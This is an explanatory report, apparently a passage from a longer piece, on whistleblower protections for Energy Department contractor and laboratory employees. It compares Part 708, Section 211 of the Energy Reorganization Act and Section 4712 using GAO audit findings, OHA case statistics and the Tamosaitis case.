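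The department was carrying out an executive order of April 2025 that required several agencies to put expiry dates on regulations issued under certain energy laws. Part 708 was included because it is based partly on the Atomic Energy Act. The order's standard term was one year, which the department applied to 21 of the 28 parts. It gave the other seven five years because the Secretary considered them important for protecting staff, sites, materials and information. The department set no expiry date for some nuclear safety rules, partly because it might have trouble finding contractors without them.

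The department's rule on penalties for mishandling classified information got the same one-year date, so the date was probably not aimed at whistleblowers in particular. But the department had to decide which rules were important enough for a longer term, and it left out Part 708, even though employee reports are one way it learns about dangers at its sites.

The Department of Energy argued in general terms that energy markets and technology keep changing, and that agencies do not review old rules unless forced to. It also stated a policy of withdrawing any regulation that is neither required by statute nor critical to the public interest. The case for regular review is reasonable, but changes in energy technology have little to do with whether a contractor should be able to demote someone for reporting a hazard.

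The Secretary could have kept a rule from expiring by extending it for up to five years at a time, and the department promised to ask for public comments before letting one lapse.

Marshall (2026) reported in *DOE moves to sunset ‘outdated’ regulations* that critics said the plan bypassed public comment and would hinder safety. Fourteen state attorneys general objected mainly to the procedure. In their *Comments on Direct Final Rule Entitled “Zero-Based Regulating”* (2026), they argued that the department had not explained why each rule should expire or what would replace it. They also pointed out that the White House's regulatory office had classed the change as significant, while the department called it uncontroversial.

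Their strongest point was that Part 708 could end if the department did nothing. An agency normally has to act, and give reasons, to repeal a rule, but under this plan a rule would expire unless the department acted to keep it. The State Attorneys General called this a repeal "with a delayed effective date".

The department withdrew the direct final rule on 9 July 2026, four days before it was due to take effect. It had published an ordinary proposal with the same content on the same day in May as the direct final rule, and the withdrawal left that proposal in place, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). The department has to answer the comments before it can adopt the proposal, and it has set no date for doing so. It appears not to have issued a final rule by early December 2026. A copy of the Code of Federal Regulations from 6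 August has the same protected acts and exclusions as before.

The Department of Energy (2026) proposed a one-sentence clause under which Part 708, its whistleblower rule for contractor employees, would expire 365 days after the final rule takes effect unless the Secretary extends it. The clause makes no provision for unfinished cases. A case appealed to the director of the Office of Hearings and Appeals nominally takes 375 days from filing, so Part 708 could expire before the end of a case filed on the day the final rule took effect.

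## How have whistleblower complaints at Energy Department sites turned out?

Employees have rarely won in the decisions that the Energy Department publishes. Their overall success rate is hard to establish because the department appears to publish no full count of how Part 708 complaints end, and some disputes end in a private settlement or another forum.

### What auditors found in 87 case files

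The most detailed study is GAO's *Department of Energy* (2016), an audit of whistleblower protection requested by three Democratic senators. GAO picked the ten sites with the largest budgets that had at least one Part 708 complaint. It asked for every complaint from fiscal 2009 to 2014 and received 87, or about 15 a year. GAO staff also visited Los Alamos and two former weapons-material sites, Hanford in Washington State and Savannah River in South Carolina. GAO warned that results from these sites might not hold for the whole department.

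GAO did not publish a tally of how the 87 complaints ended, but it gave examples. In several cases, the 90-day filing limit was among the reasons for dismissal. An investigator found one complaint too vague to describe a protected disclosure. When the employee appealed with more detail, OHA treated it as a changed story and ruled against her. Another employee wanted to wait for an inspector general's documents, which he thought would support him. OHA refused to wait and dismissed his case when he did not supply the details it had asked for.

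In a random sample of 30 complete files, GAO found that 22 employees appeared to have no lawyer, while lawyers submitted 26 of the 30 contractor responses. Lacking a lawyer probably hurt employees' chances, because the process includes motions, appeals and a hearing before a judge, but GAO did not compare outcomes for employees with and without lawyers.

The Energy Department itself seldom punished contractors for retaliation. In 20 years it issued two violation notices, in 2005 and 2008, and one warning letter, in 2004. Both notices followed rulings by the department's Office of Hearings and Appeals (OHA), so employees did sometimes win in that period.

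The department has issued few notices partly because few employees win their cases. Its enforcement office acts only when retaliation has been confirmed by a ruling from OHA, the Labor Department or a court, or by the contractor's own admission. If an employee loses or settles, the office usually has nothing to act on. But the department had also made little effort to find confirmed cases, since its enforcement staff did not routinely ask the Labor Department for its findings and knew of no court rulings.

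### A correct warning that lost

One of the 87 cases concerned nuclear weapons drawings at a site GAO does not name. An employee reported that his employer was letting people change classified drawings without an approved change notice, which could allow unauthorised changes. OHA rejected his appeal without deciding whether he was right. It reasoned that his facts, even if all true, did not support a plausible claim that he reasonably believed he was revealing fraud, gross mismanagement or a substantial violation of the law. The department's inspector general later confirmed that the contractor had done what he described.

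The case depended on how serious the problem was, and his evidence of what had happened did not help him show that. GAO thought he might not have framed his argument as well as he could have. A lawyer would probably have explained why a missing change notice matters on a drawing of a nuclear weapon, but an engineer could easily leave that out as obvious.

### An award the employee could not enforce

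The Energy Department found that a contractor had retaliated against a whistleblower named Cornett and awarded Cornett $300,000 in compensation. Cornett then sued the department to make it enforce its own order. In 1998 a federal judge called the department's whistleblower rule, Part 708, "a mere milquetoast of a regulation" and dismissed the suit because the rule did not require the department to do anything.

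The deciding question in this case arose only after the employee had won. The department rewrote the rule the following year, but it still does not have to penalise a contractor that ignores an order, and GAO concluded in 2016 that employees still could not force the department to do so. One award from the 1990s does not show how often contractors refuse to pay. Most contractors probably pay, since they depend on the department for their next contract.

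### What staff said about retaliation

Complaint records miss workers who are unwilling to complain, so surveys of the whole workforce are a useful check. In 2011 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body that advises the department, criticised the safety culture at a waste treatment plant under construction at Hanford. The department ran several workforce surveys afterwards.

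Outside experts surveyed staff at five other sites, and between 62 and 92 percent replied. At four of the sites, 60 to 70 percent of the contractor employees who answered agreed that management does not tolerate retaliation for raising concerns. The fifth survey covered a construction project at Los Alamos, where the figures for three contractors were 65, 75 and 78 percent. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, reported that roughly a third of employees at the four sites disputed the statement, which is a slight overstatement because those who did not agree may have been unsure. Still, employees are likely to report fewer of the problems they see if a third of them cannot say that management forbids retaliation.

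At 12 sites, including Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, the Energy Department's local offices and the contractors assessed themselves. Department reviewers found leading questions, log-in screens warning that computer activity might be monitored, and summaries that played down or omitted bad results. Three months later, the department published an overview saying the self-assessments had "provided valuable insights".

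GAO also examined separate surveys at Hanford and Savannah River, where response rates were as low as about 5 percent. In one Savannah River survey, 18 of 97 employees replied. Replies dropped off within hours, after someone asked whether the electronic folder for completed forms was anonymous. A low response rate is especially misleading in a survey about fear, because the most frightened people are probably the least likely to answer, which makes the workplace look more open than it is.

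There was also no agreed standard for a good survey result. The contractor at the Hanford waste plant was pleased when 63 to 74 percent of staff agreed that they could raise concerns without fear. Independent reviewers asked a similar question at the same plant and got 72 to 80 percent agreement, but classed the area as needing attention.

### The department's reply and the six recommendations

GAO made six recommendations, and the department accepted five. Glenn Podonsky, the department's senior official for safety and security oversight, wrote that the department had made progress but "acknowledges that work remains", according to the Center for Public Integrity.

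The department rejected a recommendation to evaluate the pilot scheme now known as Section 4712, the general contractor statute, and whether it would solve problems with Part 708. It argued that its inspector general ran the scheme and that it had no authority to evaluate the inspector general. GAO answered that the department was responsible for putting the scheme into its contracts and did not know how many included it. Officials had also told the auditors that the pilot added little because Part 708 was already robust, but nobody had tested that claim. OHA tracked how quickly it handled cases and how well its staff wrote decisions, but had not assessed whether the programme protected people.

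Three recommendations were still open in April 2024, when Senator Charles Grassley wrote to the Energy Secretary about them (Office of Senator Grassley, *letter to Secretary Granholm*).

 The Office of Senator Grassley (2024) also asked how many violation notices the department had issued for retaliation in each year since 2016. By May 2026 GAO listed only one recommendation as open:

| Recommendation | April 2024 | May 2026 |
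|---|---|---|
| Measure independently whether staff feel free to raise concerns | Open | Open, partially addressed |
| Make the offices that take in employees' concerns more independent | Open | Closed, implemented |
| Evaluate the Section 4712 pilot | Closed | Closed, not implemented |
| Make retaliation over nuclear safety a punishable violation | Closed | Closed, implemented |
| Collect findings of retaliation from the Labor Department and elsewhere | Closed | Closed, implemented |
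| Define a "chilled" workplace and what happens to contractors that create one | Open | Closed, implemented |

"Implemented" is a generous label for two of these recommendations. One concerns chilled workplaces, where staff are afraid to speak up. Grassley's letter quotes GAO's earlier view that a policy revised in January 2018 did not define the steps the department should take against contractors. GAO now cites the same revision and accepts that it "broadly" defines them. The other concerns the offices that receive employees' concerns. GAO accepted an internal checklist for judging their independence, although the department still does not dictate where a contractor must place its office.

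The open recommendation would do the most to show whether employees trust the system. The department carried out 11 safety-related assessments in fiscal 2025 and planned to report in 2026 on the lessons from its safety culture surveys.

### The record since 2019

Few people take a complaint as far as the DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals (OHA). In its annual report for fiscal 2023, OHA (2024) counted 13 employees with Part 708 cases before it in fiscal 2020, four in 2021, seven in 2022 and four in 2023. That is at most 28 people in the first four years of the revised rule, which took effect at the start of fiscal 2020, and fewer if some cases carried over between years. The weapons and clean-up sites alone have roughly 85,000 contractor workers, so fewer than one worker in 20,000 had a case before OHA in 2023.

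These numbers are lower than GAO's 15 complaints a year, but GAO counted complaints when employees filed them. OHA counts only those that reach it, after a field office could have dismissed them or the two sides could have settled.

OHA spends far more of its time on security clearances than on retaliation complaints, so a laboratory scientist is much more likely to come before it over her clearance. It received 144 clearance cases in fiscal 2023, many of them from laboratories in New Mexico, California and Tennessee. In the same year it handled the department's first case under Presidential Policy Directive 19, which forbids federal agencies from using a person's clearance to punish them for a protected disclosure.

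The annual report gives no outcomes or totals for relief, so the best substitute is a count of published decisions. The table below counts 16 entries, starting in May 2020, from two copies of the online list kept by the DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals (OHA). Each entry appears once, under the label OHA gave it.

| OHA's label | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Complaint denied or dismissed | 5 |
| Appeal denied | 6 |
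| Appeal over jurisdiction denied | 1 |
| Summary judgment, winner not stated | 1 |
| No outcome given | 3 |

No case on the list is labeled as a win for the employee or an order for relief. The 12 denials and dismissals involve only nine people, because some lost both at the hearing and on appeal. The list also can't show how many complaints failed before a hearing, because a field office's dismissal reaches the Office of Hearings and Appeals only if the employee appeals.

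Nine losses are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If each case had a one-in-four chance of winning, and the cases were independent, all nine would lose about 8 percent of the time. With a one-in-ten chance, all nine would lose about 39 percent of the time. The nine losses therefore make a high success rate unlikely, but they do little to distinguish a low rate from zero.

It also leaves out at least four decisions from 2026, all involving laboratory sites. In one, *In the Matter of* (DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals, 2026), a former employee of Kiewit Nuclear Solutions alleged retaliation for raising concerns about safety procedures for spent nuclear fuel at Idaho National Laboratory. Another (DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals, 2026) concerns a radiation control technician at Los Alamos. A ruling for the employee in even one of the four would change the overall pattern of outcomes.

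Some employees win on procedure. In 2017, before the revision, DOE's Office of Hearings and Appeals (OHA) granted two appeals over jurisdiction, according to its *Whistleblower Cases*. One involved the filing deadline and the other the requirement to use the employer's grievance procedure first. Winning such an appeal lets the complaint proceed but does not establish retaliation.

Cases can also take much longer than the rule's schedule. Curtis Hall, who had worked for a clean-up contractor at Hanford, filed his complaint on 8 June 2023, according to the DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals (OHA, 2025). It reached OHA 161 days later, compared with about 55 days on the nominal schedule. The investigation took another 174 days, although the rule allows 60, or 90 with an extension. OHA published the judge's decision in May 2025, almost two years after Hall filed, and lists the complaint as denied.

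### Settlements, other forums and silence

The largest payment in GAO's study was a $4.1 million settlement paid in 2015 to Walter Tamosaitis, a manager at the Hanford waste plant. After he warned in 2010 that the plant's design was unsafe, his employer took him off the project, put him in a basement office and eventually dismissed him. The company settled after a long court battle, without admitting wrongdoing. Settlements like this are not included in counts of decisions by the Energy Department's Office of Hearings and Appeals (OHA).

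Nobody knows how common settlements are. The department did not track them, and when GAO tried to collect the figures at three sites, it could not verify that they were complete. Many agreements also forbid the employee to discuss the case.

OHA's figures also omit most people who took their complaint to the Labor Department or another forum instead, so a low number of Part 708 cases could partly reflect well-advised employees choosing those forums.

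Employees who never file complaints are the hardest to count. At one site, a contractor used a freedom of information request to obtain records of an employee's contacts with the department's concerns office, then warned staff at a meeting not to take concerns there. The number of concerns from its employees fell sharply. The federal manager of a concerns office told GAO, "if I had a concern, I would not use it." The former manager of a contractor's concerns office says she lost her job partly for talking to the auditors, which the contractor denies.

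### Weak claims or a weak remedy?

Employees could be losing because most of their claims are weak. Contractors have good reason to settle when the evidence is against them, so the cases that reach a judge may be the weaker ones. Lawyers who take a share of the winnings turn down claims they expect to lose, which may be why so many complainants have no lawyer. The burden of proof is fairly favourable to employees, so a judge who still rules for the contractor may be right.

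Critics blame the department's whistleblower protections for these outcomes. *GAO Report Confirms DOE has Failed to Protect Whistleblowers*, from the watchdog group POGO, quotes Senator Edward Markey as saying that the department had "utterly and completely failed" to protect whistleblowers. GAO's audit supports the narrower claim that a factually correct warning can fail, as in the weapons-drawings case, and that a successful claim can go unenforced, as in Cornett's. GAO chose these cases to illustrate problems, so they do not show that most of the people who lost deserved to win. Dismissals for missing the 90-day limit do not show that the claims were weak either, because they leave the merits undecided.

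Settlements do not fully fix the system either, because a contractor's offer depends on what it expects to lose by refusing to settle. If OHA almost never rules for employees, someone whose only option is Part 708 has little to bargain with, unlike Tamosaitis, who had a lawsuit.

On this evidence, the remedy looks weak for people without a lawyer, however strong or weak the average claim is. OHA officials told GAO that they could not take sides because they are neutral judges. That is a fair response to calls for more lenient judges, but it doesn't settle who should help an employee turn a technical concern into a legal claim. The department's concerns offices process the paperwork, but GAO found that they are not responsible for helping employees argue their case.

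Better data would help separate the two explanations. The department could publish the reason for each dismissal, the results for complainants with and without lawyers, and the number of settlements. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates commercial reactors, already monitors even unproven allegations of retaliation at the plants it licenses, because its officials believe these can discourage other workers as much as proven ones.

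## What does the law for nuclear workers add?

Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act lets some laboratory employees take a stalled complaint to federal court, which Part 708 does not. The Labor Department handles these complaints, so the agency that owns the laboratory does not decide the case. But Section 211 covers a much narrower range of warnings. It protects employees who raise possible violations of nuclear law, and someone who reports fraud or an ordinary workplace hazard usually has to rely on other protections.

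### Which employers it covers

Congress extended the law, then called Section 210, to the Energy Department's contractors in October 1992, the year the department wrote Part 708. According to the Department of Labor's *Legislative History of the Energy Reorganization Act, 42 U.S.C. § 5851* (1992), the same amendments gave employees 180 days instead of 30 to complain. They also explicitly protected employees who raise warnings inside their company.

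The *Energy Reorganization Act (ERA)* covers companies that hold or seek a nuclear licence, their contractors, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Energy Department. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department agency that investigates complaints under the law, publishes the text.

The law for nuclear workers covers an Energy Department contractor or subcontractor only if the department indemnifies it, meaning the government promises to pay the company's liability to the public for a nuclear accident. The Department of Energy's *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (2021) explains that the Act both authorizes and requires the department to indemnify its contractors. The companies that run the weapons laboratories should therefore qualify. An employee of a small subcontractor may have to check the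 contract.

The statute, unlike Part 708, excludes contractors under Executive Order 12344, which governs the programme that builds reactors for submarines and aircraft carriers.

### Which warnings it protects

An employee can tell her employer about an alleged violation of the Energy Reorganization Act or the Atomic Energy Act. She can also start or assist a proceeding to enforce either Act, or testify about them before Congress or in a federal or state proceeding.

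Unlike Part 708, the statute does not list department officials as recipients of disclosures. An employee who went straight to the field office would probably rely on a broader clause, which protects employees who take part in "any other action to carry out the purposes" of the nuclear Acts.

Section 211 also protects an employee who refuses to do something that either Act makes unlawful, if she has told her employer what is illegal about it. Part 708 sets more conditions for refusing work, but Section 211 does not protect an employee who refuses legal work only because she reasonably fears injury.

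Because the law's protection is limited to nuclear law, the case of the Oak Ridge engineer who reported the ventilation alarm could depend on what the alarm detects. She can probably allege a breach of safety rules based on the Atomic Energy Act if it detects radioactive dust, but probably not if it detects solvent fumes in a machine shop. A warning about an AI system would need a similar link to nuclear law.

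A worker who raises a concern about a nuclear matter may still not be protected. In a case against Energy Northwest, which runs a nuclear power plant in Washington State, an employee named Sanders disagreed with colleagues about one internal report on a problem at the plant. A federal appeals court held that this "single expression of a difference of opinion" was too loosely connected to a concrete, continuing safety concern, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Sanders v. Energy Northwest* (2016). An engineer who thinks a colleague has underrated a risk would therefore do well to explain what could go wrong and which rule it would break.

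On paper, Section 211 is more lenient than Part 708 about disclosing secrets, because it has no clause on classified information. It excludes employees who deliberately violate the Atomic Energy Act without their employer's direction, which probably includes anyone who knowingly leaks Restricted Data. An engineer who accidentally attached a classified page to her warning should keep her claim. Her employer could still argue that it dismissed her for the security breach rather than the warning, and she could lose her clearance.

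### From OSHA to federal court

Under the Labor Department's *Procedures for the Handling of Retaliation Complaints Under the Employee Protection Provisions* (eCFR), an employee can file a complaint with OSHA by telephone, in any language, without first using the laboratory's grievance procedure. If her employer never posted the required notice about Section 211, the 180-day filing period ordinarily starts only when she learns of her rights.

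If the Oak Ridge engineer takes this route, OSHA sends her complaint to the contractor, which has 20 days to respond. OSHA then checks whether the facts suggest that the contractor knew or suspected she had given a warning, and that the warning contributed to her demotion. A demotion soon after a warning can be enough. OSHA drops the investigation if the contractor shows by clear and convincing evidence that it would have demoted her anyway. Otherwise, OSHA should issue its findings within 30 days of her complaint.

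Either side then has 30 days to object. An objection suspends any order OSHA has made and sends the case to an administrative law judge at the Labor Department, who hears the evidence afresh. If the engineer wins there, the contractor must normally reinstate her with back pay at once, even if it appeals, and only damages are delayed. Under Part 708, by contrast, she could get her job back during an appeal but no money. Appeals go to the Labor Department's Administrative Review Board and then to a federal appeals court.

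The rules call for the board's final decision within 90 days of the original complaint. This is hardly realistic, since OSHA's investigation and the time for objections can take 60 of those days. A House of Representatives report criticized "extensive delays" in 2003, and in 2005 Congress allowed employees to start again in a federal district court. An employee can do this, after giving 15 days' notice, if the Labor Department has made no final decision after a year and she has not delayed the case in bad faith.

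### How the remedies compare

The burden of proof is the same as under Part 708. Most of the differences lie in who decides and what happens afterwards:

| | Part 708 | Section 211 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the warning | Legal violations, danger, fraud, waste or mismanagement | Violations of nuclear law |
| Time to complain | 90 days | 180 days |
| Who investigates and judges | Energy Department | Labor Department |
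| No final decision after a year | Employee keeps waiting | Employee can sue in federal court |
| Damages for distress | Not listed | Available |
| Contractor ignores the order | Energy Department may act through the contract | Employee or Labor Department can sue |

Cornett could not make the Energy Department enforce an award under Part 708, but under Section 211 an employee in that position can sue the contractor directly.

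Employees also have more control over settlements. The Labor Department cannot settle a case without the employee's consent, while a contractor's offer can end a Part 708 case against her wishes.

Section 211 also separates the hazard from the employment dispute. The Energy Department may not delay action on a substantial safety hazard because a retaliation case is pending. If the employee loses, the department may not consider that outcome when deciding whether the hazard exists.

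### Why an employee must choose

In the Code of Federal Regulations, Part 708's bar on pursuing the same facts under another law specifically names the Labor Department's procedure. The rule gives no reason, but the bar is presumably meant to stop two departments from reaching conflicting decisions about the same dismissal. One sentence in Part 708 seems to allow both routes because it treats only binding arbitration as an obstacle, but relying on it would be risky given the explicit bar on Labor Department cases.

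Section 211 has no matching bar, so an engineer who starts with Part 708 can still switch to OSHA until the 180 days run out. An engineer who starts with OSHA can switch to Part 708 only if the Labor Department finds that it has no jurisdiction.

The choice is hardest when a warning is only partly about nuclear safety. Suppose the engineer reports that a manager hid the alarm fault to protect his bonus. If she goes to OSHA and a judge decides that her warning did not concern nuclear law, that may count as a ruling on the merits, and she could lose access to Part 708 as well. Starting with Part 708 would protect her complaint about mismanagement. But a judge's decision there nominally takes 265 days, so she would have to drop the complaint long before she knew the result.

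### Walter Tamosaitis and the mixing tanks

Walter Tamosaitis, the Hanford manager who received the $4.1 million settlement, used Section 211 to take his case to court. The Energy Department had hired Bechtel to build a plant that would turn nuclear waste into glass, and Bechtel had subcontracted work to Tamosaitis's employer, URS Energy & Construction. Judge Marsha Berzon's opinion for the federal appeals court, *Tamosaitis v. URS Inc* (Berzon, 2014), takes its background from his allegations. No jury ever tested them, but the emails below were in evidence.

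Tamosaitis led a study of 28 technical problems with the plant, and all but one had a solution by October 2009. The remaining problem was how to mix the waste in some of the tanks. He feared that poor mixing could let explosive hydrogen build up and plutonium clump together, which might start a nuclear chain reaction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hanford nuclear weapons site whistle-blower wins $4.1-million settlement* (2015). He wanted until September 2010 to solve the problem, but Bechtel wanted to close the issue by June, and missing that date would have put a $6 million fee at risk.

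When Bechtel announced it was closing the issue, Tamosaitis took a list of 50 environmental and safety concerns to a meeting and sent it to a URS manager. He also emailed outside consultants, hoping they would object. On 1 July 2010 Bechtel's project director wrote to the URS manager: "Walt is killing us. Get him in your corporate office today." The director forwarded a message in which Energy Department staff invited him to use it "to accelerate staffing changes". URS removed Tamosaitis from the project the next day.

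| Date | Event | Time since removal |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2010 | He complains to OSHA | 4 weeks |
| 7 September 2011 | He gives notice that he will go to court | 14 months |
| 9 November 2011 | He sues | 16 months |
| 7 November 2014 | Appeals court revives his case | 4 years 4 months |
| 12 August 2015 | He settles | 5 years 1 month |
| July 2016 | Planned start of the trial | 6 years |

The Labor Department had not made a final decision in the 404 days before he gave notice. Much of the later delay came from the courts. The trial judge ruled against him. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, heard his appeal in November 2013 and decided it exactly a year later.

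### What the appeals court decided

URS argued that Bechtel, its customer, had ordered the removal. Their contract let Bechtel demand the removal of anyone "incompetent, careless or otherwise objectionable". The court held that an employer is liable if it knowingly carries out a customer's retaliation, whatever its own motives. It also doubted that "objectionable" could cover someone who raised safety concerns. After the ruling, the law firm Pillsbury advised employers that acting solely at a customer's direction is not a defence. The laboratories' operators have one dominant customer, the Energy Department, and could not excuse a retaliatory dismissal by saying that one of its field offices had demanded it.

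The court also held that Tamosaitis had a right to a jury. Section 211 does not mention juries, but the Seventh Amendment guarantees one in many claims for money, and he was seeking damages for distress and harm to his reputation. Employers can demand a jury too. When the court refused to rehear the case, Fletcher (2015) reported in *Appeals Court Declines to Review Jury Trial Decision in Tamosaitis Case* that, according to his lawyer, no appeals court had previously confirmed the right to a jury under Section 211. The ruling binds federal trial courts in California, where Livermore is. Workers can also cite it in Tennessee and in New Mexico, where Los Alamos is, but judges there don't have to follow it.

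Tamosaitis lost his claim against the Energy Department because he sued 36 days too early. The one-year wait runs separately for each employer named in a complaint, and he had added the department to his in December 2010. The trial judge had also found that the department was not an employer he could sue under the statute, but the appeals court did not decide that question. It remains unclear whether a contractor's employee can sue the department for pressing the contractor to remove her.

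His first complaint named the wrong URS company, and the trial judge thought that correcting it had restarted the one-year period. The appeals court disagreed, because the right company had known from the start that the complaint was aimed at it. Laboratory staff could easily make the same mistake, since many operators are subsidiaries or joint ventures.

### The company's account and the settlement

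URS never conceded that it had retaliated. It only assumed this for the purposes of one motion, in which it argued that it was not responsible. The appeals court first wrote in its opinion that URS had accepted the point, but corrected the wording in 2015.

The trial judge had largely accepted the company's case, finding that Bechtel alone was responsible for the removal and that Tamosaitis had kept his job, received bonuses and done other meaningful work. Tamosaitis replied that he had gone from supervising a $500 million programme to supervising nobody, and that since 2012 he had lost bonuses worth $30,000 to $100,000 a year. URS had offered him other posts, but the main one was abroad. His lawyer claimed that he had no meaningful work for 15 months, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Hanford Whistleblower Agrees to $4.1 Million Settlement* (2015). The appeals court held only that a jury could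 reasonably side with him.

URS laid him off in 2013. AECOM, which had bought URS by the time of the settlement, told the Los Angeles Times that it settled to avoid "the cost and distraction of litigation" and strongly disagreed that the company had retaliated. A contractor's costs in such a case also depend on whether the government reimburses its legal bills.

His employer also disputed his technical warnings, but the Energy Department took them seriously. Within months its officials found that the plant's design and construction did not meet federal safety standards, and by 2013 the department had halted work on two of the plant's main buildings. His concerns therefore had substance, but this does not prove why URS moved him.

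A Hanford watchdog group thought the settlement might be the largest ever for an Energy Department whistleblower. In a smaller case, the Labor Department in 2014 ordered another Hanford contractor to reinstate Shelly Doss, an environmental specialist whom the contractor had fired in 2011. The department also awarded her $20,000 for distress and $10,000 for the contractor's "callous disregard" of her rights. The $10,000 appears to be punitive damages, which the department cannot order under Section 211, so she probably relied at least partly on one of the environmental laws it also enforces. Those laws generally give employees only 30 days to complain and make it easier for the employer to defend itself.

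### Why nuclear workers have their own law

The usual justification for Section 211 is that regulators need information from the people doing the work. Berzon quotes an earlier ruling that the law keeps "employer intimidation" from cutting off the information that reaches nuclear safety agencies. An inspector cannot watch every weld or test, and a mistake at a nuclear site can harm people who live far from it. On this view, it also makes sense to tie a contractor's coverage under the law to its indemnity, because a government that has promised to pay for an accident has a direct financial interest in hearing about the danger beforehand.

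Other industries now have similar laws. Berzon describes as "similarly structured" the whistleblower section of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud. She also relies on a case under the railway safety law. Both laws use the contributing-factor test, which nuclear workers gained in 1992, ten years before Sarbanes-Oxley.

The right to move a case to federal court seems to have spread in the other direction. Sarbanes-Oxley already included this right when Congress added it to the nuclear law in 2005, and employees under Sarbanes-Oxley have to wait only 180 days to use it.

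## Does the general law for federal contractors cover laboratory staff?

Section 4712, the general whistleblower statute for employees of federal contractors, almost certainly covers laboratory staff unless the warning concerns intelligence work. It makes no exception for the companies that run laboratories. An employee has three years to complain and can take a stalled case to a federal jury after about seven months. The exclusion for intelligence work could matter a good deal for AI, because a classified AI project may well have an intelligence agency as its customer.

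### From pilot scheme to permanent law

Congress created Section 4712 in the defence authorization act of January 2013 as a four-year pilot starting that July. Congress made it permanent in December 2016, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. The statute applies to most civilian agencies, and a similar one covers contractors of the Pentagon and NASA, according to the National Law Review.

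Section 4712 protects employees of contractors, subcontractors and organisations that receive federal grants. In 2016 Congress added subgrantees, which receive part of another organisation's grant, and personal services contractors, who work for an agency much like its own staff but under contract.

Unlike Part 708, the statute does not require a connection to an Energy Department site. That makes it the most useful of the three laws for a university researcher on a Genesis Mission project, if her university receives the money through a federal grant or contract.

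### What an employee can report, and to whom

The employee must reasonably believe that her information is evidence of one of five kinds of wrongdoing:

- gross mismanagement of a federal contract or grant
- grossly wasteful spending of federal money
- abuse of authority in connection with such a contract or grant
- danger to the public's health or safety, if it is both substantial and specific
- violation of a law, rule or regulation that relates to such a contract or grant

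The violation must relate to a contract or grant, which is usually easy to show at a laboratory because the operator runs the whole site under one federal contract. Unlike under Part 708, the violation does not have to be "substantial".

The general law's clause on danger is narrower than Part 708's, which covers danger to employees as well as to the public. The Oak Ridge engineer's faulty ventilation alarm might endanger only the people in one building, and her employer could argue that they are not "the public". She would do better to report the fault as a violation of a safety rule, if the laboratory's contract requires it to follow that rule.

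The U.S. Code lists who can receive a protected disclosure. Outside the company, the list covers members of Congress, representatives of congressional committees, inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office, federal employees who oversee or manage the contract, the Justice Department and other law enforcement agencies, and courts and grand juries. It does not include journalists. Inside the company, the recipient must be someone responsible for investigating, discovering or addressing misconduct, so an engineer who tells only a senior colleague may have no protection.

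The National Law Review predicts that congressional committees will ask contractor employees for tips after the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. An employee who responds by writing to a committee aide is more clearly protected under Section 4712 than under Part 708.

The statute also protects an employee who gives evidence of a contractor's misconduct in any court or administrative proceeding about waste, fraud or abuse on a federal contract. This could cover a colleague who testifies in state court about fraud, while Part 708 would not.

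Section 4712 does not give anyone a right to disclose classified information. But like Section 211, it has no equivalent of Part 708's clause on improper disclosures, so sending one classified page to the wrong person should not defeat an otherwise valid claim.

No agreement, policy, form or condition of employment can waive an employee's rights under Section 4712, so a laboratory cannot require new staff to give them up to be hired.

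### From the inspector general to a jury

An employee first complains to the inspector general of the agency involved, which for a laboratory is the Energy Department. The inspector general must investigate unless the complaint is frivolous, does not describe retaliation that the statute forbids, or repeats a matter already addressed in another proceeding that the employee started. The Secretary of Energy then decides the case based on the inspector general's report.

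| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Employee complains | 3 years from the retaliation |
| Inspector general reports or rejects the complaint | 180 days, plus up to 180 more if the employee agrees |
| Secretary decides | 30 days after receiving the report |
| Employee can sue if there is still no order | 210 days after complaining, or 390 with the longest extension |
| Employee must sue | 2 years from the day she could first do so |
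| Either side can challenge the Secretary's order in an appeals court | 60 days |

An employee who used all the time available would reach court just over six years after her demotion. One who complained the next day and refused any extension could sue in seven months, whereas she would have to wait a year under Section 211 and could never sue under Part 708. Agreeing to an extension therefore delays her right to sue, though the delay may be worthwhile if the investigation is going well.

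The general law gives employees more privacy than Part 708 does. The inspector general can disclose information about an employee only if she consents, if the Privacy Act or another federal law permits it, or if the investigation requires it. The last exception is broad, because it is hard to investigate a demotion without asking the employer about it. The contractor also receives the final report.

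The Secretary can order the contractor to reinstate the employee, compensate her (including back pay) and pay her reasonable legal costs. If the Secretary denies relief, or the time for a decision runs out, the employee can sue the contractor in a federal district court. The court hears the case afresh, and either side can demand a jury. The inspector general's findings and an order denying relief are both admissible, so an unfavourable investigation could hurt her case before a jury.

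The burden of proof comes from the law for federal employees and is the same as under Part 708 and Section 211.

If a contractor disobeys an order, the Secretary must ask a court to enforce it, and the employee can also ask. The court can add exemplary damages, which are meant to punish. These provisions would have given Cornett the means of enforcement that Part 708 did not. The order stays in force during an appeal by the contractor unless the appeals court suspends it.

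One exception could matter more at laboratories than at ordinary suppliers. A contractor may not retaliate even if a government official asks it to, unless the request is a directive that leaves the contractor no choice and the official has the authority to give it. A field office manager's formal order to take an engineer off a project might qualify if the manager had the power to issue it, but a hint that she should move elsewhere would not.

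It is hard to judge how well the process works for laboratory staff, because the department declined to evaluate the scheme while it was a pilot.

### Are the laboratory operators bound?

The statute does not define "contractor", but a company that runs a laboratory under a federal contract fits the ordinary meaning of the word. Part 708 supports this reading because its list of alternative remedies includes the whistleblower rules in the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Agencies apply Section 4712 through that regulation, which sets purchasing rules for the whole government. Listing the whistleblower rules would be pointless if the department's contractor employees could not use them.

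In the department's own purchasing rules, *Scope of subpart* introduces the section on contractor whistleblowers but describes only the Part 708 programme, not Section 4712. A purchasing rule cannot override an act of Congress, so the omission does not remove anyone's protection. But a laboratory manager who consulted only these rules might never learn that the statute exists. To guard against this, the statute requires agencies to ensure that contractors inform their employees of their rights in writing.

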